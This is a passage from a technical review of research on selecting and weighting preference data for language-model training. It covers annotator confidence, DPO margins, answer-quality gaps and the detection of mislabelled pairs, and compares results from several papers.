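| Qwen2.5-7B, Helpful | 54.4 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 61.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

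Training on the most confident 30% of the weak labels beat training on all of them in all six rows, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Weighting beat the top 30% in all six, usually by less than 4 points but by 12.1 for Qwen on Helpful. The best cutoff was 30% in four rows and 40% in the other two. Afzali and colleagues recommend weighting because a trainer can't know the best cutoff in advance.

They also compared weighting with training on human labels for the whole dataset, including the 30% used to train the annotator. Weighting scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the full HH-RLHF data, where human labels scored 71.9 and weighting 69.9. In another experiment on HH-RLHF, a student whose annotator was trained on 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, while a student trained on all the human labels scored 69.7%. Using an annotator reduces only the number of human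 labels needed, since the student still needs the prompts and answers of the unlabelled pairs.

GPT-4, used as a second judge, broadly supports the weighted students' advantage over students trained on human labels. Across three datasets, it preferred the weighted 13-billion-parameter OPT student to its starting model 56.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the same student trained on human labels. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, the figures were 83.1% and 77.8%. These comparisons did not include the filtered students, so the evidence for filtering comes only from the reward model.

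### Cleaner labels or less training?

Filtering changes how long a student trains as well as which labels it sees. Afzali and colleagues trained every student for five passes through its data. They had about 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs left for the student, so a student trained on the top 30% saw about 15,000 pairs and took less than a third as many training steps as one trained on all of them. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, extra passes mostly lowered win rates. A shorter run might therefore score higher even if its labels were just as noisy.

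Training on a random 30% of the pairs for the same five passes would distinguish between the two explanations, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes this comparison. The paper also doesn't report how often the top 30% of labels agree with human ones. Across all HH-RLHF pairs, the agreement was 63 to 64%. If the remaining 36% or so were random errors, a 30% subset would need an error rate below about 24% to beat the full set. The subset may well be that accurate, but the published figures don't confirm it.

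The weighted students saw every pair, so a difference in training length can't explain their scores. But their scores may not be comparable with the filtering scores. The weighted HH-RLHF scores of 69.9 and 75.2 also appear in a comparison of student sizes, which gives different scores for training on human labels than the filtering experiment does. With human labels, OPT-1.3B scored 64.4 in the filtering experiment and 71.5 in the size comparison, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.8 and 71.1. The paper doesn't explain the change.

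Filtering looks better than weighting when each is compared with the human-label score from its own experiment. Training on the 30% of labels the annotator was most confident in beat training on human labels by 3.3 points with OPT and 9.5 with Qwen. Weighting scored 1.6 points lower than human labels with OPT and 4.1 higher with Qwen. The original comparison, which favoured weighting, may still be right, but its gaps of 2 to 4 points are weak evidence when the human-label score differs by 7 to 9 points between the experiments.

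The lead of 70.3 over 69.7 is too small to count as a win, since every score comes from a single training run. For OPT-1.3B on Helpful, the score fell from 68.0 to 66.3 between the top 50% and the top 40%, then rose to 70.1 at the top 30%, although each subset lies inside the one before. Swings of this size suggest a good deal of chance variation. The standard deviations in the appendix show only how the largest students' scores varied across three portions of the test prompts. On HH-RLHF they ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and a new training run would add further variation.

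A student's score also depends on the starting model it competed against. Each starting model had learned to imitate the chosen answers in its own training data, so students trained on human labels competed against models that had imitated human choices. If human choices produce better starting models, those students had less room to improve. Some starting models also gave poor answers. When asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean, one replied that it didn't have the specific information, and another answered a request for a summary with a sentence from its own instructions. Part of a student's score may therefore come from fixing such failures.

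In the paper's largest comparison, which covers three training losses and three datasets, the weighted method averages 5.2% higher than Tao and Li's unweighted method. But the two methods also train their annotators differently, and the weighted method's annotator agrees with people more often, so the gain comes from both a better annotator and a better use of its labels.

Afzali and colleagues say on their project page that the gains shrink as the student grows. The Qwen students fit this pattern. On HH-RLHF, weighting's lead over human labels fell from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 at 14 billion. The OPT students show no clear trend, with the lead going from −1.6 to 5.2, 11.5 and then 4.4 points as they grew.

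### When the annotator is sure and wrong

Confidence helps least with systematic errors, because an annotator can be as sure of a learned mistake as of a correct rule. Afzali and colleagues show several pairs where the annotator disagrees with the human label. In one, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and the annotator prefers "You can download it from your browser" to a reply with a link to a website. Its confidence is 0.9999, which implies a 1 in 20,000 chance of error. Neither answer justifies such certainty. The annotator gave a confidence of only 0.03 to another pair, whose two answers both read "You're welcome." Giving that pair little weight is clearly right, since a model can learn nothing from its label.

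The researchers also created systematic errors by training annotators on helpfulness data mixed with harmlessness pairs whose labels they had flipped. They picked pairs with a large quality gap so that each flip rewarded clearly harmful behaviour. As the share of flipped pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted student's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3 to 65.1, while the score under Tao and Li's method fell from 70.1 to 62.2. Weighting reduced the drop but did not prevent it, because the annotator had learned the wrong preference and the student was trained on its labels.

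Training the annotator on unbalanced data causes a milder version of the same problem. When 80% of the annotator's training pairs concerned harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, the weighted student scored 3.1 points lower on helpfulness than with an even split, even though the student's own pairs were evenly split.

### Tests with samples of equal size

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) includes the random control missing from the preference experiments, but for other tasks. It covers multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics and chess puzzles, where a label is an answer or a move that the trainer can check. Every selection rule received the same number of examples.

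On multiple-choice questions, selecting the labels to which the annotator gave the highest probability barely helped. All eight students scored within 0.4 points of their scores with random selection. When the researchers showed the annotator five worked examples before measuring its confidence, selecting by confidence raised scores by 0.4 to 3.2 points over random selection.

Earlier work found larger gains with a different measure of confidence. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the annotator each question several times, rewording it or reordering the options, and kept the half of the questions on which its answers varied least. This raised accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons between training sets of equal size. Most gains were under 1.5 points, but on a dataset of ethical judgements they ranged from 8 to 20 points. On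 that dataset, students trained on unfiltered labels had done worse than their annotators. The filtered sets also contained several versions of each question, which may itself have improved accuracy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues got their best results with a learned measure they call a trust function, a small network that uses the annotator's internal activations to estimate the probability that a label is correct. They trained it on a separate dataset with known answers, then used it to rank the weak labels. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on the top-ranked labels came within 0.6 points of students trained on correct labels.

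On chess, the trust function also changed which puzzles the students saw. It favoured puzzles with low difficulty ratings, more than random selection or plain confidence did. A student may benefit from easier puzzles as well as from cleaner labels, so the researchers ran two controls. The first drew random weak labels but matched the trust function's mix of difficulties, leaving about as many wrong labels as in an ordinary random sample. The second kept the trust function's puzzles and replaced the annotator's moves with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved by students from the Qwen3 family:

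| Student | Random | Random, matched difficulty | Confidence | Trust function | Trust function's puzzles, correct labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that the trust function gained over random selection for the smallest student, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points for the 4B student. The two largest students did slightly worse on the easier mix, so their gains must come from something else, probably cleaner labels. About 95% of the trust function's chess labels were correct.

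Replacing the other 5% with the official answers lowered every student's score a little. A chess engine often rated the annotator's supposedly wrong move above the official one. Tao and Li similarly found that a disagreement with the human label is often not an error.

### What a student can learn from easy examples

A filter that favours easy examples may remove the ones a strong student could learn most from. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, explain when this happens, again for classification. They assume that an example can contain an easy pattern that both annotator and student can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both. The annotator labels an example reliably if it contains the easy pattern. The student needs reliable labels to learn the hard pattern, so it can learn it only from examples that contain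 both patterns. Shin and colleagues call the share of such examples the overlap density.

Suppose an annotator labelling preference pairs of proofs can judge how clearly a proof is written but can't check its logic. If one proof is clear and correct and the other is muddled and wrong, the annotator picks the right one because it is clear, and the student can learn from the label that correctness matters. If both proofs are correct but only one is clear, the label is just as reliable, but the student learns nothing about logic from it. If both are clear and one contains a subtle error, the annotator has to guess. Keeping only the most confident labels removes the guesses but doesn't separate the first kind of pair from the second.

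Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error for examples that contain only the hard pattern. It applies within each class, under conditions on how the data and the student behave:

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon_2 + d_H - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - d_O - u).$$

Here $\varepsilon_2$ is the annotator's error rate on these hard examples, and $d_H$ is how often the student's answer differs from the annotator's label on them. For correctly labelled examples with both patterns, $d_O$ is how often the student's answer differs from the label, and $u$ is the share on which its answer is unstable under small changes to the input. The term $c$ measures how closely the mislabelled hard examples are connected, through similar inputs, to those correctly labelled examples. With $\varepsilon_2 = d_H = 0.4$, $c = 0.8$ and $d_O = u = 0.05$, the student's error is at most 22%, against the annotator's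 40%. If $c$ falls to 0.5, the bound rises to 44% and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Their method for finding overlapping examples first sets aside the examples on which the annotator is unsure, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. It then compares each remaining example with that group, using the inner product of their feature vectors, and marks the ones that resemble it closely. Low-confidence examples are therefore still useful, because they show what the hard pattern looks like. The account leaves out pairs in which the two patterns conflict, such as a clear but wrong proof against a muddled but correct one, where the annotator would be confident but mistaken.

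The chess results partly fit this account, since the easier mix of puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. But the trust function's overall gain was largest for the 4B and 14B students, so the benefit of cleaner labels can outweigh the loss of hard examples.

### Using the student's knowledge

A trainer can also keep the uncertain examples and find better labels for them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used other datasets with known answers to train a classifier that estimates whether the student can already answer a question correctly. They trained the student on its own answer where the estimate exceeded 0.8, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a 14-billion-parameter student and a 1.8-billion-parameter annotator, accuracy on each of three question-answering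 datasets was about 2.5 points higher than with ordinary training on weak labels. The method beat its best competitor by about 1 point on two datasets and by less than 0.1 on the third. The questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer was correct. Applying the method to preference pairs would require a way to tell when the student can identify the better answer.

The student also affects how much harm an error does. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a theoretical paper on students that are linear in their labels, Li and Cai (2026) split an annotator's error into a part that the student can represent, and so copies, and a part that it filters out. In one example, two sets of annotators have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The paper covers numerical labels and the choice between annotators, but if its result carries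 over to choosing preference pairs, the subset with the fewest wrong labels may not be the best. A few errors that follow a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer, could do more harm than a larger number of scattered ones.

Li and Cai also prove that a trainer can't always tell from unlabelled data which annotator to trust. They construct two situations in which the inputs and all the annotators' labels are the same but the best choice of annotator differs, so the trainer needs some correct labels to decide.

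Such labels can also set a cutoff for confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues hold back a small set of examples with known answers and measure the error rate $\hat r$ among the $n$ examples that score above a proposed cutoff. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate above that cutoff is no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 such examples, a measured error rate of 4% and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 9.5%. The trainer picks the cutoff that keeps the most data while holding the limit under a target. With a 10% target, this kept 16.1% of the researchers' weak labels, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%. The guarantee holds for a single cutoff fixed in advance, so trying many cutoffs weakens it. For preference pairs, the trainer would also need comparisons with labels known to be correct, and HH-RLHF's human labels are too noisy for this.

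## Should training favour clear-cut pairs or close ones?

Selection by annotator confidence favours clear-cut pairs, where the annotator is least likely to be wrong. But a student may learn little from a comparison it already gets right, so it could learn more from close pairs. Two studies ranked pairs by DPO's implicit reward margin, and one got the best results with small margins while the other got them with large margins.

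### Two opposite results

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied how best to choose answer pairs for labelling when only a limited number can be labelled. They trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback (a dataset labelled by GPT-4), then had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. They ranked pairs of these answers by the policy's own implicit margin and sent only the selected pairs for labelling by PairRM, a reward model they treated as the ground truth.

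The pairs had not yet been labelled with the better answer when they were selected, so selection used only the size of the margin. The researchers tried choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, and separately tried drawing one pair per prompt at random and then choosing among the prompts. With both methods, selecting the smallest margins gave the highest win rates, followed by random selection and then the largest margins, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the final answers. The paper plots these win rates without giving exact values.

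Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised the win rate sharply. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered it.

When pairs were selected within each prompt, PairRM agreed with the policy's ranking on 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin pairs. The policy was therefore close to guessing on the smallest-margin pairs and had more to learn from their labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on the largest-margin pairs overfits to cases where the model is already confident. DPO also gave little weight to labels that agreed with the policy's large margins, because training continued from the same policy that had produced those margins.

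In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used datasets that already had labels. They computed one margin with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They computed another by comparing a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities before and after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. Because the labels already existed, these margins could be negative, which means that the scorer gave a higher score to the answer labelled as worse.

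In their first experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. People had labelled TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest Skywork margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
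| Skywork margins near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative Skywork margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Both margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on randomly selected pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Pairs with large margins did better than random in four of the six, but on TL;DR the pairs with the largest implicit margins did almost 16 points worse. A large margin from a single scorer is therefore not a reliable reason to choose a pair. Implicit and Skywork margins are only weakly correlated, and many pairs with a high implicit margin have a strongly negative Skywork margin.

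The combined method, which the researchers call BeeS, favours pairs on which both scorers support the label. It converts each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combines them as if the scorers' errors were independent:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both scorers give 0.8, the combined score is 0.94. If one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, the combined score is 0.5, and the pair probably won't be selected.

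The researchers then selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, to train 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 students. They tested the students on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares a student's answers to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. On this measure, the base student scored 19.5% with the selected pairs, 12.3% with 6,000 random pairs and 17.3% with the full dataset. The instruction-tuned student scored 30.0%, 22.7% and 28.6%. Across these and two other settings, the selected pairs beat random ones by 4.9 to 10.1 points and the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points.

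### The same ranking under another name

Large margins also did well in a study that measured how difficult pairs were. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's loss on the pairs it hadn't seen. They repeated this three times and counted pairs with a high average loss as difficult.

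For a given model, the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls as the margin $m$ rises. Ranking pairs from easy (low loss) to difficult (high loss) is therefore the same as ranking them from the largest positive margin to the most negative. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a margin of zero, and a higher loss means that the model's implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer. Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the lowest losses, so it is a form of large-margin selection.

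Compared with DPO on the full dataset, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The researchers chose the 50% cutoff after seeing results on AlpacaEval 2's questions, though with a different judge, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. They also acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer answers. For Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose by 9.8 points and the length-controlled rate by 6.7.

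Students did about equally well on the easy pairs whether these were sorted by difficulty or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

### Are difficult pairs mislabelled or too hard?

Deng and Gao's teams both favour large positive margins, but for different reasons. In Deng and colleagues' account, the annotator compares the two answers' true scores with some added error. The error reverses some labels and weakens the preferences the student learns, as Liang and colleagues derived for random flips. A large true margin makes the error less likely to reverse the label. Selecting on a margin that includes the error also favours pairs where the error happened to support the chosen answer, which exaggerates the learned preference and offsets some of the weakening.

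The two distortions may not cancel. If the selected pairs are all consistent with one rule, the student can lower its loss indefinitely by strengthening its preferences, so the trainer needs to stop early or limit how much the student changes.

Gao, Li and colleagues argue instead that difficult pairs exceed the student's capacity. They offer three pieces of evidence. First, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a dataset of about 7,000, and the student's performance still declined when training reached them. This shows that the original labels were not nearly all wrong, but many still could have been. If half were wrong, half would still be wrong after flipping, and the labels would carry no signal before or after.

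In a second, more selective test, they used ArmoRM, a reward model, to find and correct mislabelled pairs. This raised the length-controlled win rate only from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. This suggests that label errors are not the main cause, provided ArmoRM can identify them.

Third, larger students could use more of the data. Among Qwen2.5 models, a 3-billion-parameter student did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter one with the easiest 81%. The dataset's labels were the same for every student, so we would expect this result if capacity were the limit. But larger students may also tolerate wrong labels better. In Im and Li's experiments, flipped labels harmed an 8-billion-parameter model less than a 3-billion-parameter one.

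Deng and colleagues report that when they trained students only on the pairs with the most negative margins, the loss fell about as fast as it did on the pairs with the largest positive margins, but the students' answers got much worse. This result is hard to explain by capacity alone. Such pairs may look difficult in a mixed dataset because they contradict the majority, but on their own they are consistent with each other and train the student towards worse answers.

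### How large should the gap be?

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether training works best on the most clear-cut pairs, which match the best available answer with the worst. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the student itself and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate student on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair.

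The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answer was the highest-scoring of the 200:

| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
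| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

A rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models, but the exact position often mattered little. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, any rejected answer from that point up to the mean gave a score within half a point of the best. The clearest result was that pairing the best answer with another very good one lowered the score by 8 to 22 points, compared with pairing it with one two standard deviations below the mean.

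The lowest-scoring answer was also a poor choice for three of the four models. Training on it produced the lowest loss but not the best win rate, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers. With $n$ samples, the highest and lowest scores lie roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, so more sampling produces more extreme pairs. The researchers argue that such a wide gap leaves DPO little to learn. That part of the argument is loose because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which depends on the policy's own margin, and that margin is zero for every pair at the start of training.

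Their practical method takes the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of a much larger sample as the chosen one. Performance rose for all four models as the larger sample grew, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200 answers. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method therefore works without a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, as the similar results in the middle of the table would suggest.

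Large margins can also make training unstable. Deng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on large-margin pairs for two passes. They lowered $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, from 0.1 to 0.01. Both models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass avoided the problem.

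### Does it matter how good the answers are?

A difference in quality between two answers may be useful for training even if both are poor. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from this difference even when the preferred answer is no better than what it could write itself. Imitating that answer would teach the model nothing or make it worse, but preference training can push it further in the direction that separates the better answer from the worse one.

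They demonstrated this by counting section headings in bold type. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After it learned to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. After DPO training on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two, the average rose to 81.1, far more than in any answer in the data, because the model was turning almost every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it was 6.1. DPO could presumably exaggerate other irrelevant differences between the answers, such as length, in the same way.

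The effect on real quality was smaller. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write answers and paired each with an answer from the 3-billion-parameter version. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

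Their full recipe applies this idea to Tülu 3, an open model with published training methods. The developers of Tülu 3 collected answers from a pool of 22 strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter student. Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts but replaced everything else:

1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is no stronger than the student, writes the chosen answer to each prompt.
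2. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is weaker still, writes the rejected answer.
3. The student trains on the pairs with DPO, with no one checking which answer is better.

The labels are weak because they are based only on the assumption that the larger model wrote the better answer, which is sometimes wrong. The student nevertheless matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation, and the recipe avoided roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation costs. Further analysis showed that the chosen answers must not be much worse than the student's own. Once they met that condition, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

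The researchers also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each input feature. The student learns to prefer a weak teacher's labels over those of an even weaker one. Even if training on either teacher's labels alone would harm the student, the difference between them provides a useful training signal and, with high probability, improves a student that is already strong.

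A simplified example shows why. Suppose the correct rule is a direction, and the student's weights have a component of 0.6 along it, the better teacher's 0.2 and the worse teacher's 0.1. Copying either teacher would lower the student's component. But subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better teacher's leaves 0.1 in the right direction and cancels the mistakes they share. Mistakes that only the better teacher makes remain, so the student would learn those too.

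In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give more weight to the quality of the answers. Two excellent answers can have the same small margin as two useless ones, so they argue that margin alone is not enough. They scored every answer by its similarity to one from GPT-4o, then computed the mean and variance of the scores for each prompt. They put the third of the prompts with the highest variance in one group, divided the rest into a high-quality and a low-quality group, and trained on the labels the datasets already had.

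Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, had an AlpacaEval win rate of 17.7% with the low-variance, high-quality group. Its win rate was 11.6% with the low-variance, low-quality group, 8.6% with the high-variance group, 13.5% with a random third and 18.2% with the full dataset. With Mistral-7B, the groups' scores differed by no more than 0.6 points, so the effect doesn't appear with every model.

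To test margin alone, the researchers selected from the low-variance prompts without regard to quality. Llama's win rate fell from 17.7% to 13.7%, about the same as with a random third. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, it fell from 25.2% to 8.6%. Selecting for quality alone didn't help either. Under SimPO, the highest-quality third gave a win rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.9% for a random third and 6.3% for the third with the lowest variance.

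The researchers repeated one set of experiments with three random seeds. The high-quality, low-variance group averaged 16.8%, compared with 13.2% for random selection, with standard deviations below 1 point. The paper describes these as SimPO runs, but the scores match its DPO results, so the much larger SimPO effect may have been measured with only one seed.

Lee's and Geng's results are less contradictory than they look. A low-quality group can contain chosen answers that are worse than even Geng's low standard, whereas a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters usually writes competent answers.

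### Can the reliability of the labels explain the conflict?

Close pairs may be more informative when a reliable annotator labels them after selection, but more often mislabelled when they already have weak labels. This could reconcile the conflicting results, but it is an inference from comparing the six papers, none of which tests it.

The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose a correctly labelled close pair moves the student $k$ times as far in the right direction as a clear-cut pair does, with the same random variation. Wrong labels multiply the average movement by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate, so close pairs are the better choice if

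$$k\,(1-2e_{\text{close}}) > 1-2e_{\text{clear}}.$$

If the annotator is equally accurate on both, any $k$ above 1 is enough. If it mislabels 40% of close pairs and 10% of clear-cut ones, $k$ has to exceed 4. The studies fit this explanation to varying degrees:

| Study | Who labelled, and when | Whose scores set the margin | What worked best | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | PairRM, after selection | The student | Small margins | Good |
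| Deng and colleagues | People, GPT-4 or PairRM, before selection | A reward model and a small policy | Large positive margins | Partial |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4, before selection | Copies of the student trained on other pairs | Large positive margins | Good, unless capacity is the cause |
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM, before selection | ArmoRM | Wide gaps, but usually not the widest | Partial |
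| Geng and colleagues | No one; the larger model's answer wins | None; the gap is between two models | Wide gaps | Good |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 or people, before selection | Similarity to a GPT-4o answer | Similar scores, high quality | Poor |

Lee's result is the clearest exception. The team used the existing UltraFeedback labels, as Deng's did, but training on the prompts with the greatest variance gave the worst results. They suggest that the labels on those prompts are less reliable, because the dataset's ratings agree less with the team's own scores. But they measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 whenever both sets of scores are nearly constant. If the dataset rates two answers 3.0 and 3.1 and the team's scores are 0.81 and 0.80, the similarity is 0.9997, although the two rankings are opposite. High similarity on close pairs is therefore not evidence that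 their labels are more accurate.

Another exception comes from Deng's experiments on the Llama-UltraFeedback dataset, where large margins beat random selection even though the labels came from PairRM, the annotator that Yang's team used. The base student scored 21.1% with the largest Skywork margins, 18.9% with the largest implicit margins and 11.6% with random pairs. The choice of annotator alone therefore can't explain why the results differ. Nor can the timing of the labelling alone, because a label is equally accurate whether it is added before or after selection.

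The trainer can use the sign of the margin only when the pairs already have labels. Keeping the largest positive margins then also removes every label that disagrees with the scorer's ranking. Yang's team could not do this. PairRM later ranked 37% of their largest-margin pairs in the opposite order to the policy, so that group included what Deng's team would count as both the best and the worst pairs. Lee's variance has no sign either, and the widest gaps did worst in both Yang's and Lee's studies.

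It also matters whose scores are close. In Xiao's experiments, the annotator rated the two answers almost equally, so its label was little better than a guess. In Yang's experiments, the student rated them almost equally, while the annotator may have rated them far apart. On this reading, the most useful pairs are those that the student rates almost equally but the annotator rates far apart.

A third difference is how much preference training the student has already had. Yang's student had learned from 10,000 pairs before selection began, so pairs with large margins contained little that it had not already learned. Deng's base student had received no preference training, so it could still learn from such pairs. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that large margins were useful in earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues because training started from a base model with very few labels.

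One of Deng's baselines offers some support for this. It selects pairs whose two answers fit the prompt about equally well, judged by how much the prompt helps a model predict each answer. Compared with random selection, these close pairs raised the instruction-tuned student's scores by 5.5 and 3.4 points on two datasets, but changed the base student's scores by only +1.6 and −0.5. On UltraFeedback, the instruction-tuned student scored higher with these pairs (28.2%) than with the pairs with the largest Skywork margins (26.3%).

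An experiment could separate these explanations by having a reliable and a weak annotator label the same pool of pairs, then using each set of labels to train students with and without earlier preference training. If label reliability is the main cause, both kinds of student should do better on close pairs than on clear-cut ones with the reliable annotator's labels, and worse with the weak annotator's. If earlier training is the main cause, the best choice of pairs should depend more on the student than on the annotator.

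## Can a model find the wrong labels in its own training data?

A trainer often has a fixed pool of labelled pairs and no better annotator to check them. Several methods use the student to check the labels. They train it on the pool, look for labels that contradict what it has learned, and continue training on a corrected pool. Selective DPO makes a similar check once, before the main training run. Repeating the check lets the selection improve as the student does, but it also lets the student's mistakes affect what it learns next.

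### Common patterns first, odd labels later

These methods rely on neural networks learning general patterns before they fit noisy examples. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence for this order. Suppose the better answer is obvious in a group of similar pairs, but random flips have made 20% of the labels wrong. The correct labels all push the student in the same direction, so it soon prefers the better answers. When its implicit reward margin reaches $\log 4$, the point where the effects of correct and wrong labels on the student cancel out, a correct label has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.61, so a high loss is a good sign of a wrong label.

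This sign fades as training continues. At that margin, a wrong label has a weight of 0.8 in the gradient and a correct one 0.2, so the student can still lower its loss by memorising the wrongly labelled pairs one at a time. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, tracked the gradient over three passes of DPO with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. As the student learned the easy pairs, the harder ones made up a growing share of the gradient, until fewer than 30% of the pairs accounted for more than half of the gradient energy, a measure of how strongly each pair affects the model's updates. Once the student has memorised a wrong label, the loss is low and the pair looks correctly labelled. The check therefore has to happen after the student has learned the common pattern but before it has memorised the exceptions.

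### Why the DPO loss is a poor detector

Preferences are rarely as clear as in that example, and Liang and colleagues show that the DPO loss separates correct labels from wrong ones poorly when preferences are less clear. Suppose a reliable annotator would prefer the better answer only 60% of the time, and 30% of labels flip at random. The flips pull the preference that DPO aims to learn towards one half, from 0.60 to 0.54. A fully trained student then gives a correct label a probability of 0.54 and a wrong one 0.46, so the losses are 0.62 and 0.78. If the student's estimates are still off by 0.04, both probabilities can be 0.50 and the losses equal.

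In general, a wrong label is sure to have the higher loss only if the student's estimates are within $\delta$ of their targets, where

$$\delta < \frac{1-2\eta}{2}\,(P_1 + P_2 - 1).$$

Here $\eta$ is the flip rate, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the true preferences for the better answer in the correctly labelled and wrongly labelled pairs, respectively. If both preferences are 0.9, $\delta$ can be as large as 0.16, so flips on clear-cut pairs are easier to find. But the filter has to be used midway through training, when the estimates are still rough.

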